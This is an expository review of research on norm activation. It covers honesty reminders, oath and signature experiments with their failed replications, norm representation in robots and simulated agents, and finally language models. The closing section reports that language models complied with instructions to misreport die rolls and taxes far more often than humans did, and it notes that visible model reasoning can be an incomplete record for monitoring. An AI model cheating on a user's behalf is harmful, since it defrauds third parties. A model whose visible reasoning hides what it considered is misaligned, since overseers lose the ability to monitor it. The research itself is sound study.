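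Approval may still matter, because a non-significant effect in one experiment could be real. But the result is a warning for campaigns in places where a norm has broken down. *Do the Right Thing* gives systemic corruption and high-crime cities as examples. An official who believes that all his colleagues take bribes may not be swayed much by hearing that they all condemn bribery.

### Recalling the Ten Commandments

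Honesty is a convenient norm for experiments on reminders because nearly everyone accepts it and cheating is easy to reward. In a common test, people solve puzzles, mark their own work and are paid for each one they say they solved.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely used this test in a 2008 study that became one of the most cited on dishonesty. They thought people cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest, so a moral reminder should make cheating harder to excuse. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. The 229 participants first wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. They then had four minutes to work on 20 grids of numbers, looking in each for two numbers that added up to exactly 10. Nobody told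 them that half the grids had no solution. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they solved.

Some participants tore out the page of grids, kept it and reported only a total, so nobody could check that total. The others handed in their work.

| What people recalled | Could cheat | Could not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten books | 4.22 grids | 3.06 grids |
| Ten Commandments | 2.77 grids | 3.12 grids |

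People who had recalled books apparently cheated by about one grid, and people who had recalled the Commandments apparently didn't cheat at all.

Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a method that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 students. Among those who could cheat, the students who recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.31. No laboratory found a clear effect in the original direction, and results were no closer to the original in laboratories with more religious students.

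This rules out a difference anywhere near the original 1.45 grids under these conditions. It is weaker evidence on whether a moral reminder can restrain people who are cheating, because hardly anyone was. Among students who recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, and that difference could be due to chance.

Some of the apparent cheating in the 2008 study may also have come from how the researchers counted solved grids. For people who could cheat, they used the number claimed, but for everyone else they counted the grids in which the person had circled the right numbers. Anyone in the second group who solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers would therefore lower that group's count. When Verschuere and colleagues counted the same way, the difference between the two groups after recalling books rose from 0.15 to 0.56 grids. But the difference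 was larger still after recalling the Commandments (0.83), so even this way of counting doesn't support the claim that the reminder reduced cheating.

The Commandments are also a rather indirect reminder. At most two of them, those against stealing and bearing false witness, have much to do with overstating a puzzle score, and students have to make that connection themselves.

### Signing before or after

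A declaration of honesty on a form is much closer to the act of reporting. People usually sign such declarations at the end, when they have already decided what to report. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. The idea appealed to governments because moving a signature box costs almost nothing. It also tested norm activation neatly, since both groups signed the same words and only the timing differed.

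The reported effects were large. In the first laboratory experiment, 37% of people who signed at the top overstated their puzzle scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top supposedly reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage.

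*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people, in which signing first did not reduce cheating. The team included all five original authors. In one experiment, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which should average 13. They reported 14.76 on average if they signed first and 14.48 otherwise, so both groups cheated a little. The last experiment repeated the first one from 2012 with 1,235 people instead of 101, which gave it a good chance of detecting an effect as small as a sixth of a standard deviation. The original effect on puzzle scores was more than one standard deviation.

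Unlike the students in the Ten Commandments replication, many of these people cheated. In the experiments that could identify individual cheats, between 23% and 56% of people in the comparison groups did so, which left plenty of cheating for signing first to reduce. Several of the researchers then corrected the record for a wider audience in the Scientific American article *When We’re Wrong, It’s Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*.

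Kristal and colleagues also posted the old insurance data, in which the two groups' mileages had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates the reliability of behavioural research, showed that someone had fabricated the data. As many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new odometer readings showed no sign of rounding. Data Colada couldn't tell from the data who had fabricated it. The journal retracted the original paper that year.

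The first laboratory experiment turned out to be unsound too. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) found eight suspicious rows in the experiment's spreadsheet. The rows were duplicated or out of order, and they showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Hidden records in the file indicated that someone had moved participants from one condition to another by hand. The 2012 paper therefore provides no evidence for signing first.

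#### Signing compared with not signing

Kristal and colleagues note that they tested where people sign, not whether honesty declarations work at all. In a statement in *Living #24*, on the Many Co-Authors website, Mazar points out an odd pattern in the wider research. Several studies found that people were more honest if they signed a declaration beforehand than if they signed nothing, though one field study of exams found more cheating. Yet studies found no difference between signing beforehand and signing afterwards, or between signing at both points and signing only afterwards.

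A declaration at the bottom of a form might work as well as one at the top, because people can often see before they start that they will have to sign. But this doesn't explain why, in the die-rolling experiment, people who signed nothing reported much the same totals as everyone else. Published comparisons between signing and not signing may also overstate the effect of signing because studies that found no effect went unpublished, as happened with priming.

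### A test of 21 oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath in an experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The final version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*. Mazar and Ariely are two of its 42 authors, but Zickfeld handled and analysed the data, which are public.

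Participants sorted numbers into odd and even, and earned more the faster they did it. They then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew what everyone had earned, so they could calculate *tax compliance*, the share of a person's income that they reported. People earned only 49p on average, so an honest person paid about 17p in tax.

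Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the 21 oaths did significantly better than no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points in the researchers' statistical model. The table shows the plain oath and some of the others, most of which added a sentence to it.

| Content of the oath | Tax compliance | People who under-reported | Significantly better than no oath |
|---|---|---|---|
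| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| I will be honest in this study (plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| I will be honest when reporting my income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Honesty brings money to the Red Cross | 85.6% | 25.8% | No |
| Most people agree that honesty is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | Yes |
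| 89% of people in similar studies were honest | 86.7% | 23.4% | Yes |
| I am an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| I swear upon my honour | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| I want to earn my fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

The overall effect is small, at 0.09 standard deviations. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.27 for oaths and similar commitments, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 from a series of experiments in several countries, although the oath increased dishonesty in one of them. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a larger effect, in which a signed oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, but the difference was not quite significant even on a one-sided test.

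Small effects can still be useful when the remedy costs so little. The best oath reduced the tax lost to evasion from 21.9% to 11.6%, but it may not do so on a real tax return, with thousands of pounds at stake.

#### Naming the act

The plain oath reads "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study". The most successful oath replaced "in this study" with "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Nothing else changed, so comparing the two is an unusually clean test of the effect of specificity.

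Zickfeld and colleagues report that no oath was significantly better than the plain one after they corrected for 20 comparisons. This seems too cautious for the specific oath. Their test used average compliance, but the share of people who under-reported at all was 27.5% with the plain oath and 18.5% with the specific one. A standard test of that difference gives a p value far below .001 even after correction. The evidence that other differences in wording matter is much weaker.

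A vague promise probably leaves people room for excuses. Someone who has promised honest information "in this study" may think this refers to the questions about her age and nationality, and not count underreporting her income by a few pence as a breach. This is the same problem of applicability as when people don't think of an apple core as litter. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that its oath was much better at preventing selfish lies, which cost the other player money, than lies that benefited both players. Here too, people may not think the oath applies to a lie that helps everyone.

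By contrast, none of the wordings about trust, honour or character worked better than the plain oath. They concern what kind of person someone is, or how others see her, rather than what she is about to do. This result fits poorly with the theory behind the Ten Commandments experiment, that a reminder works by threatening people's view of themselves as honest. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that such appeals may work better in public, since participants in an anonymous online study cannot earn anyone's trust.

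#### Attention or information

Two of these oaths may have done well partly because they clarified the rule, and not only because they brought a known rule to mind. In a game about tax, a participant could reasonably wonder whether under-reporting is cheating or a permitted move. An oath stating that misreporting is forbidden settles the question. The specific oath does much the same by making clear that the researchers expect an honest figure at that point.

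The oath about taking money from the Red Cross is a better example of the effect of attention, because participants had already read where the tax went. It resembles Schwartz's awareness of consequences, and an oath about personal responsibility also worked better than having no oath (86.2%). Describing the same consequence as a gain for the Red Cross was less effective, but so many wordings were tested that this difference may be due to chance.

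Both oaths about social norms did better than no oath, but each was only about two points better than the plain oath, which could easily be chance. So the experiment doesn't show that mentioning what others do or approve of adds anything to a promise to be honest. The 89% figure gave people information as well as directing their attention, and the experiment, unlike Krupka and Weber's, had no group that merely thought about what others do.

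The researchers who helped choose the oaths predicted how well each would work, but their predictions were almost unrelated to the results (a correlation of 0.07). The explanations for why particular oaths succeeded therefore come after the fact, and need testing on new wordings and a different kind of cheating.

#### A delay of two minutes

Half of the people who took an oath did so before sorting the numbers, and half just before reporting their income. Compliance was 85.0% in the first group and 87.4% in the second. Sorting took at most two minutes, and in that time the oath's advantage over no oath roughly halved, from 5.1 points to 2.7. The size of this drop is uncertain because only 953 people had no oath, but the difference between the early and late oaths is clearly significant.

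Zickfeld and colleagues treat the effect of timing as too small to matter because it falls below the threshold of about five points they had set for an effect of interest. By that standard, the average effect of an oath, at 3.9 points, is also too small to matter. A reminder that loses strength within minutes fits the idea that a norm guides behaviour mainly while it is on a person's mind. But people who swore early then worked for their money, and the oath may have had less effect on them because they felt by the end that they deserved to keep it.

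This is compatible with the failure of signing first to increase honesty. Kristal and colleagues compared declarations made before and after reporting, whereas everyone in this study swore beforehand and only the gap between swearing and reporting varied.

#### Promising or just reading

People took the oath either by ticking a box or by typing it out. Typing made little difference to compliance overall (86.7% against 85.8%), but it may matter more when the oath is specific. Compliance with the most successful oath was 92.4% among people who typed it and 86.9% among those who ticked a box. Typing forces people to read every word, which is more useful if the words say exactly what to do. However, the advantage of typing did not vary significantly across the 21 oaths, so the larger gap for this one could be due to chance.

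It is unclear whether the promise itself matters. The Ten Commandments reminder asked for no promise and failed, but it may have failed because it was remote from the task. The oath experiment had no group that read the same sentences without being asked to commit to them. Zickfeld and colleagues mention earlier evidence that oaths can do better than moral reminders, and call for a systematic test. The simplest test would show everyone the sentence about reporting income from the sorting task and ask only half of them to make a promise.

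## Norm activation in robots and simulated agents

Someone who drops a leaflet usually knows the rule against littering, but a robot has no rules until it learns them or a designer supplies them. It then needs a way to work out which ones apply in its current setting. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) therefore proposed that robots working alongside people must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They based this on humans, arguing that context activates people's norms and that people keep updating them.

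In 2019 Malle and colleagues turned this proposal into a list of requirements. They cite the littering and library experiments as evidence that situations activate norms automatically, but they describe the results loosely. They say that garbage on the floor triggers the norm against littering, although people littered more on a dirty floor. They also say that the sight of a library triggers the norm of being quiet, although it had no apparent effect on students who didn't expect to go there. These mistakes matter little for the designs, since Malle and his collaborators also collected their own data on which norms people connect with which places.

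### What a machine would need

Malle and colleagues count an instruction as a norm if enough people follow it and demand that others do. They leave punishment out of the definition because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to punish anyone.

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) represents a norm as five items, ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D<sub>f</sub>*, *P*⟩. *S* is the community, *C* the context and *A* the action. *D<sub>f</sub>* is how strongly people demand the action, from −1 (strictest prohibition) through 0 (optional) to +1 (strictest requirement). *P* is how widely people comply. For silence among students in a university library, *D<sub>f</sub>* might be 0.7 and *P* 0.9.

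The 2019 paper lists six properties of human norms and what each would require of a machine.

| Property of human norms | What the machine needs |
|---|---|
| They prescribe, prohibit or permit | Prescriptions that set goals, prohibitions that stop the pursuit of goals, and permissions that let current goals go ahead |
| They depend on context | A way to recognise the context and activate the norms that belong to it |
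| Most of the community complies | An estimate of how many people comply, which the designer sets at first and the machine updates by watching and asking |
| They vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" | A number for strength, worked out from how many people comply, how forcefully they insist and how severely they punish |
| They can conflict | A way to choose the action that does least damage to important norms |
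| They form networks, with the most widely shared norms probably at the centre | Links that record which norms tend to be active together |

Malle and colleagues suggest treating a context-specific norm as a relation between an action and a context. One reason to do this rather than write the norm as a conditional, such as "if I am in a library, I must be quiet", is that in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. For a robot in the street, "if I am in a library, I must shout" would therefore also be true.

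### Recognising a context or just its features

Malle and colleagues describe two ways a setting could activate norms. A robot could detect features of its surroundings, infer what kind of context it is in, and activate the norms for that context. Alternatively, each feature could activate its own norms, without the robot having to infer the context. The second approach depends on the right features occurring together in the world.

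Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel to a library's front desk when the fire alarm goes off. (The numbers here are invented.) A robot that first identifies the context compares two possibilities, an ordinary visit and an evacuation. Evacuations are rare, so it starts by giving one a 1% chance. It then hears a siren, which happens in 95% of evacuations but also in 2% of ordinary visits, because of alarm tests and passing fire engines. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an evacuation rises to 32%. An ordinary visit is still more likely, so the robot keeps quiet and carries on towards the desk. Next it sees people hurrying to the exits, which happens in 90% of evacuations and 5% of ordinary visits. The chance of an evacuation rises to 90%, and the robot replaces its whole set of norms. It should now leave, keep the exits clear and warn anyone who hasn't noticed the alarm.

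A robot that responds to features reacts as soon as it hears the siren. The shelves activate "be quiet" with a strength of 0.6, and the parcel activates "deliver to the desk" with a strength of 0.5. The siren activates "leave the building" with a strength of 0.9 and "warn others" with a strength of 0.8. These norms conflict, so the robot compares their strengths. It then leaves without delivering the parcel and raises its voice on the way out to warn others. But it would do the same if the siren came from a film on someone's laptop, which the other robot would probably ignore.

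A designer could make the context-first robot safer by having it leave at a 32% chance of fire, since leaving when there is no fire does little harm. The 2019 paper also suggests combining the two methods. The siren would activate norms that lead the robot to consider whether an evacuation is under way, and the robot would then look for further signs of one, such as people heading for the exits.

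Malle and colleagues say that nobody knows how context activates norms in people. People might identify the context first, which resembles Bicchieri's account that they categorise a situation and then call up a script. They might instead respond to individual features, which is closer to Cialdini's account that a single conspicuous object can bring a norm to mind. To find out which is right, experimenters would have to put familiar features in the wrong place, for instance by lining a noisy bar with bookshelves and seeing whether people lower their voices.

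In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain room. Current AI models can recognise many of these relations from a photograph, but it is still difficult to work out which norms follow from them.

### The norms people name

Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes to find out which norms people associate with a setting. Each person saw four of the eight scenes and had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". On average, people named between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

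The researchers then listed the ten most common answers for each scene. Of the prescriptions, 87.5% appeared on only one scene's list, compared with only 46% of the prohibitions. Malle and colleagues give a figure of 95% elsewhere, but it covers just the top seven prescriptions for each scene. These percentages depend heavily on which scenes the researchers chose. The scenes included a library, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a public bathroom, which have little in common. If they had also included a church and a cinema, silence would have appeared on several lists.

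In a second study, 100 people saw a scene with 14 actions, half from that scene's own list and half from other scenes' lists. They accepted the scene's own prescriptions over 90% of the time, usually in just over a second, and accepted prescriptions from other scenes about half the time. For prohibitions, the difference was much smaller. People responded to prohibitions more slowly, and they recognised the scene's own no faster than those from other scenes.

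Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues report a similar test of permissions in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017). People accepted 97.2% of the actions that others had named as permitted in the scene, and 66.1% of those named for other scenes. For the library scene, the figures were 99% and 43%.

These studies show which norms people know for a setting, but they are weak evidence about which norms the setting brings to mind, because the researchers asked about norms outright. This limitation hardly matters to a designer who only wants to know how a robot should behave in a library.

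The results for prohibitions are more of a problem for context-specific designs. Malle, Rosen and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because they specify what it should do and people will expect it to follow them. But many of the norms that matter most for safety are prohibitions, which seem less tied to particular places. The best-known field research on norm activation also concerns a prohibition, the norm against littering, and prohibitions are the type of norm that context-specific designs handle worst.

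### Learning norms from other people

A robot that learns norms needs to keep track of how much evidence it has. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, use Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents each belief as an interval from α to β. Here α is the degree to which the evidence supports the norm, and β is one minus the degree to which it supports the norm's opposite, so a robot with no evidence starts at [0, 1].

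Each new observation moves both ends a little way towards what the robot has observed. If *p* is the weight it gives to new evidence, the rule is:

new value = (1 − *p*) × old value + *p* × value from the observation

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the question is whether people may talk in a library. If one person indicates that talking is allowed, the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next indicates that it isn't, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval keeps narrowing as evidence arrives, even when people disagree, and its centre moves towards the share of people who think talking is allowed.

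Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One always had accurate information about which room it was in. The other had uncertain information near the door, so it counted what it observed there as evidence about both rooms.

| Is it allowed? | People who said yes | Agent that knew where it was | Agent that was unsure near the door |
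|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

For the ten norms with human data, the first agent's intervals contained the true percentage every time, while the second agent's did so for only four. The second agent was also more confident, because it counted the same observations twice as if they were extra evidence, which narrowed its intervals. It even drew a conclusion about drinking in the library, although it had no data on this. A robot that is wrong about where it is can therefore become more confident in the wrong norms, and no one could detect the error from the intervals alone.

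The agents learned from participants' yes or no answers about whether something was permitted, which are much more informative than observed behaviour. As Malle and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, many people at a beach eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing is a norm. A robot could get some clues that queueing is a norm from the fact that people do it in much the same way and would rather not wait. Prohibitions are harder to observe, because when everyone obeys one there is nothing to see. Praise doesn't help much either, since nobody gets praised for standing in line. A robot that watched a classroom might also wrongly conclude that the teacher was breaking rules that apply only to the pupils.

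For these reasons, Malle and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which designers give the robot a starting set of norms and people then correct it. The 2020 paper describes a game for making these corrections. A robot working as a nurse's assistant in a simulated hospital proposes what it would do, and human teachers tell it if it has mistaken the context, missed a norm or misjudged a norm's importance. The robot might start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room, then learn to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication. As of 2020, the model had not been fully tested.

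### Norms with a start and an end

Many rule-based software agents use a simpler method. The programmer gives each norm an *activation condition*, which brings it into force, and an *expiry condition*, which ends it. For example, the duty to return a library book begins when someone borrows it and ends when they return it. The duty stays active after the borrower leaves the library, so it doesn't depend on the borrower's current surroundings. Ribino and Lodato describe robots that use active norms to revise their plans, adding actions the norms prescribe and deleting undesirable ones.

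Programmers call a norm active when it is in force, whereas psychologists call it active when it is on a person's mind. A student who has forgotten about her library book still has a duty to return it, so that norm is active only in the programmers' sense. A rule-based agent can't overlook a norm that is in force, provided that its program checks the norm's conditions reliably, so the problem that led psychologists to study activation doesn't arise.

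This method is weak because someone has to write the conditions. "Be quiet from entering the library until leaving it" is wrong during a fire, so the programmer adds an exception for alarms. The condition then needs more exceptions for when someone faints or a child runs towards the stairs. People deal with such cases without a rule for each. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues give the example of a library visitor whose phone rings. He whispers "hold on", walks outside and takes the call, which satisfies reasonably well both the norm about answering calls and the norm about not talking in libraries.

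### Salience as a number

Researchers who simulate societies are more interested in how norms spread than in whether a particular robot behaves well. In *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) studied agents that come to follow a norm for its own sake, which they think is more reliable and takes fewer resources than having others enforce it. In this line of work, each agent uses its experience to estimate a norm's salience, meaning how important and active the norm is in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher the salience, the more inclined the agent is to comply.

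Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, give the rule for updating it:

new salience = old salience + (sum of weighted cues) ÷ (*α* × *φ*)

Here *α* is the number of neighbours the agent has, and *φ* is a constant that keeps the changes small. The cues have the following weights.

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies, or violates the norm | +0.99, or −0.99 |
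| It sees another agent comply | +0.33 |
| It sees a violation go unpunished | −0.66 |
| It gives, receives or sees a punishment | +0.33 |
| It gives, receives or sees a sanction | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

Here, an agent that *punishes* an offender only makes him worse off, whereas one that *sanctions* him also tells him that he has broken a norm. Suppose an agent with four neighbours complies, sees two others comply, and sees one unpunished violation and one sanction. The weights add up to 1.98. If *φ* is 10, an illustrative value, salience rises by about 0.05, for instance from 0.50 to 0.55. If the agent had seen a punishment instead of the sanction, salience would have risen by 0.03.

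The agents repeatedly played a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5 points, while two cooperators earned 3 each. Agents who had cooperated could then make defectors pay a fine. With a fine of 3, sanctions led to cooperation if at least ten agents held the norm from the start, but punishment alone did not do so reliably. Sanctions also achieved cooperation at a social cost 32% lower on average.

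This result partly follows from the assumptions. A sanction raises salience three times as much as a punishment, and salience makes agents cooperate, so sanctions were bound to have an advantage. The simulation helps estimate the size of that advantage, which depends on the weights. Villatoro and colleagues tuned the weights using data from work with experimental economists, but the same weights may not suit other norms. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) provides more direct support, reporting that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a message about the norm.

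The rule also simplifies the psychology it comes from. Villatoro and colleagues cite Cialdini, whose theory separates what people do from what they approve of, but the rule adds both into one number. Because an unpunished violation always lowers salience, the rule also can't reproduce the result from the dormitory lobby, where a single piece of litter, the watermelon, seemed to make people tidier. This may be an advantage, since the later replication found that a single piece of litter increased littering.

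The salience number is closer to a belief about how seriously the group takes the norm, so it isn't really attention either. It carries over from one round to the next and makes agents slow to abandon a norm when enforcement suddenly weakens, whereas the focus Cialdini had in mind can come and go in the time it takes to walk across a car park. This kind of salience fits better with Bicchieri's theory, in which compliance depends on what people expect of others.

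### A robot that checks its actions

SONAR is a control system that applies several of these ideas in a real robot. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) explain that traditional logics of obligation are usually too slow for live conversation. They use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of two metres might count as "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "low" to a degree of 0.5, so a rule about standing at a suitable distance can apply partly, with no sharp cutoff.

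SONAR first turns data from the robot's cameras and microphones into beliefs, such as who is present and what they have just said. Fuzzy rules then give these beliefs a social meaning, so activation is a matter of degree. Once the robot has decided what to do, and just before it acts, SONAR checks whether the action suits the social context. Experiments on honesty oaths suggest that this is also when reminders work best in people. The robot doesn't need a reminder, but a late check can take account of anything that has changed since it made its plan.

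Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in casual conversations with people. A language model generated the robot's answers. In some conversations, participants role-played a hierarchical relationship that the robot had to adapt to. People found the interactions more positive and enjoyable than those with a robot that had no explicit awareness of norms, and they trusted the SONAR robot more. In computer simulations, SONAR also learned suitable behaviour for different societies from a fairly small amount of data.

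The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of norms, because the other robot also lacked proactive behaviour, and people may prefer a robot that takes initiative. A fairer test would give both robots the same initiative and switch off the social rules in only one. Enjoyment is also an indirect measure of compliance, since people may like a robot that breaks norms in an amusing way.

### Whether machines need selective activation

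People need some way to bring the right norm to mind because they can't think about everything at once. Computers are less limited in this way, but the 2019 paper argues that a robot must still restrict the number of norms it considers, because comparing each possible course of action with the whole network of norms could quickly lead to "computational explosion".

Suppose a robot knows 10,000 norms, can choose among 20 actions at each step and plans five steps ahead. It has 3.2 million possible plans, and comparing them all with every norm takes 32 billion checks. If only 50 norms are active, it takes 160 million. But each further step still multiplies the number of plans by 20, however few norms are active, and this is why the number of checks grows so quickly. If the robot checks only its next action, all 10,000 norms require 200,000 checks, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second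 as long as each check is simple.

Most norms aren't simple. It takes judgement to decide whether a whisper counts as talking, or whether a visitor has been waiting long enough to need help, so a check can take far more work than looking something up. Designers also can't write out every norm in advance. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) complains that Google Assistant has no norm against telling him the weather while he is asleep. Few people would think to list that prohibition, and Malle, Rosen and colleagues note that the number of prohibitions is infinite.

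However, vagueness also makes it harder to select norms. To leave a norm out, a robot must first determine that it doesn't apply, which may require the same difficult reasoning as checking it. Selection saves effort only if the robot can rely on a cue that is easy to detect, such as bookshelves, and these cues are sometimes wrong. The context-first robot in the library reacts late for this reason. It treats the visit as ordinary and doesn't consider evacuation norms until it sees people hurrying to the exits.

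Avoiding conflicts between norms is also a poor reason to limit which norms a robot considers. A robot that considers every norm will often find that it can't satisfy them all, but the conflict between delivering a parcel and leaving a burning building, for example, exists whether or not the robot notices it. The robot needs a way to weigh norms. In the 2020 proposal, it tries to minimise the penalties for violations, and even "be efficient" counts as a mild norm that it can weigh against politeness. It gets no reward for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not crashing into things. Designers could also set a threshold for norm strength, such as 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm off against another.

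Malle and colleagues are right that a robot must represent human norms with their exceptions, degrees of importance and ties to particular places, or people will find its behaviour strange. But this doesn't mean that a robot must activate norms the way people do. Human activation often fails, and a designer has no reason to copy those failures.

A sensible compromise would be for a robot to check a short list of serious prohibitions before every action and use context to select which other norms to check. This would fit the human data, in which prescriptions were much more specific to particular scenes than prohibitions were. In limited settings, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, the full list of norms may be short enough to check every time.

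Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, question whether a robot should settle such matters alone. They argue that norms shouldn't exist only as representations inside the machine, because people and robots may have to work out together what the context is and what a norm requires. In the library, the robot could ask the person at the desk whether the alarm is a drill. If someone is still there to ask, this would often be quicker and more reliable than further inference.

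### When the norm is the problem

A robot that always knows which norms apply may still behave badly, because a norm can be unfair, unpopular or out of date. If a European company programs its robot receptionist to ask visitors to uncover their faces, as its staff would expect, the robot will offend Muslim women who wear a veil. A robot that refuses commands containing swear words enforces a standard that its users may not have agreed to. Letting users vote wouldn't solve the problem. In the library data, 42% of people thought talking was allowed, so many people will disagree with whichever rule the robot follows.

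Asking people or watching them can also mislead a robot about what they want. Students who privately dislike heavy drinking may join in because they believe that everyone else approves of it, which social scientists call *pluralistic ignorance*. A robot that learned from these students would pick up a norm that few of them support. People who saw the robot comply would then take this as further evidence that the norm was popular. Under the salience rule, each act of compliance would add 0.33 to the total for everyone watching, and the robot could repeat it without tiring.

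Norms can also change quickly, as when many Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks in early 2020. A robot that updated its norms slowly would have kept offering its hand, while one that updated quickly might mistake one visitor's rudeness for a new norm. In Sarathy and colleagues' method, the weight *p* controls this trade-off, and no single value is right for both cases.

Better activation could make such problems worse. When people forget a bad norm, everyone gets some relief from it and can see that breaking it does no harm. A robot that never overlooked the norm would remove both benefits. Designers could find some of the bad norms with little extra work by extending the picture studies. After asking people in private what is allowed in a library, they could also ask what should be allowed.

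## Experiments on language models reminded of norms

A robot's designer has to supply its norms, but a language model has usually learned them already from text in which people complain about littering, cheating and talking in libraries. Most models will say, when asked, that misreporting a die roll for money is dishonest. Researchers can therefore test whether a norm that a model already knows affects its behaviour more when something reminds the model of it, as psychologists do with people.

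Language models are convenient subjects for norm-activation experiments because a researcher can run the same model from exactly the same starting point with and without a reminder, as often as the budget allows, and no run affects the next. In a model experiment, it would take minutes to add the group that Aarts and Dijksterhuis left out of the library experiments. It is harder to say what it would mean for a norm to be "active" in a model.

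### Where a norm can sit

A model can learn a norm in training, which adjusts the billions of numbers (its *weights*) that determine what text it produces. Storing a norm this way is closest to what psychologists call availability, since the norm is there but may not affect a given answer. Someone who has queued all morning needs less prompting to think of queues. Because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, a morning of answering questions about queueing in separate conversations has no such effect on the model.

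A norm can also be in the model's context, which is all the text it can read while producing its next output. This includes standing instructions from the *operator*, the business or developer that set the model up for some purpose. Like a sign that stays in a person's view, a rule in the context remains available to the model, but its effect on what the model does may still vary.

Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may restate a norm there. This resembles a person reminding herself of a rule, and the restated norm becomes part of the context for everything that follows. But a model could also restate the norm without it affecting the answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is an increasingly incomplete record of what a model considered.

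These experiments do not measure accessibility in the psychologists' sense, which is often measured by reaction time. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text, however obvious the next word is, so timing it would reveal very little. Researchers could instead measure how probable the word "quiet" becomes after a mention of a library. But that measure has the same problem as the lexical decision task, because the two words often occur together in text anyway.

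### Cheating on someone else's behalf

The most useful experiments on reminders are about delegated cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 390 people write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. Each person earned one cent for every point in the reported total. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty.

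Another 975 people then acted as agents. They could earn five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 received the same instructions. Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tax task from the study of honesty oaths.

When the person writing the instructions wanted as much cheating as possible, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time. The models complied about 95% of the time with dice and 60% of the time with taxes. Models still cheated when given instructions meant for humans, and many humans still refused instructions meant for machines, so the difference was not due to how people address machines.

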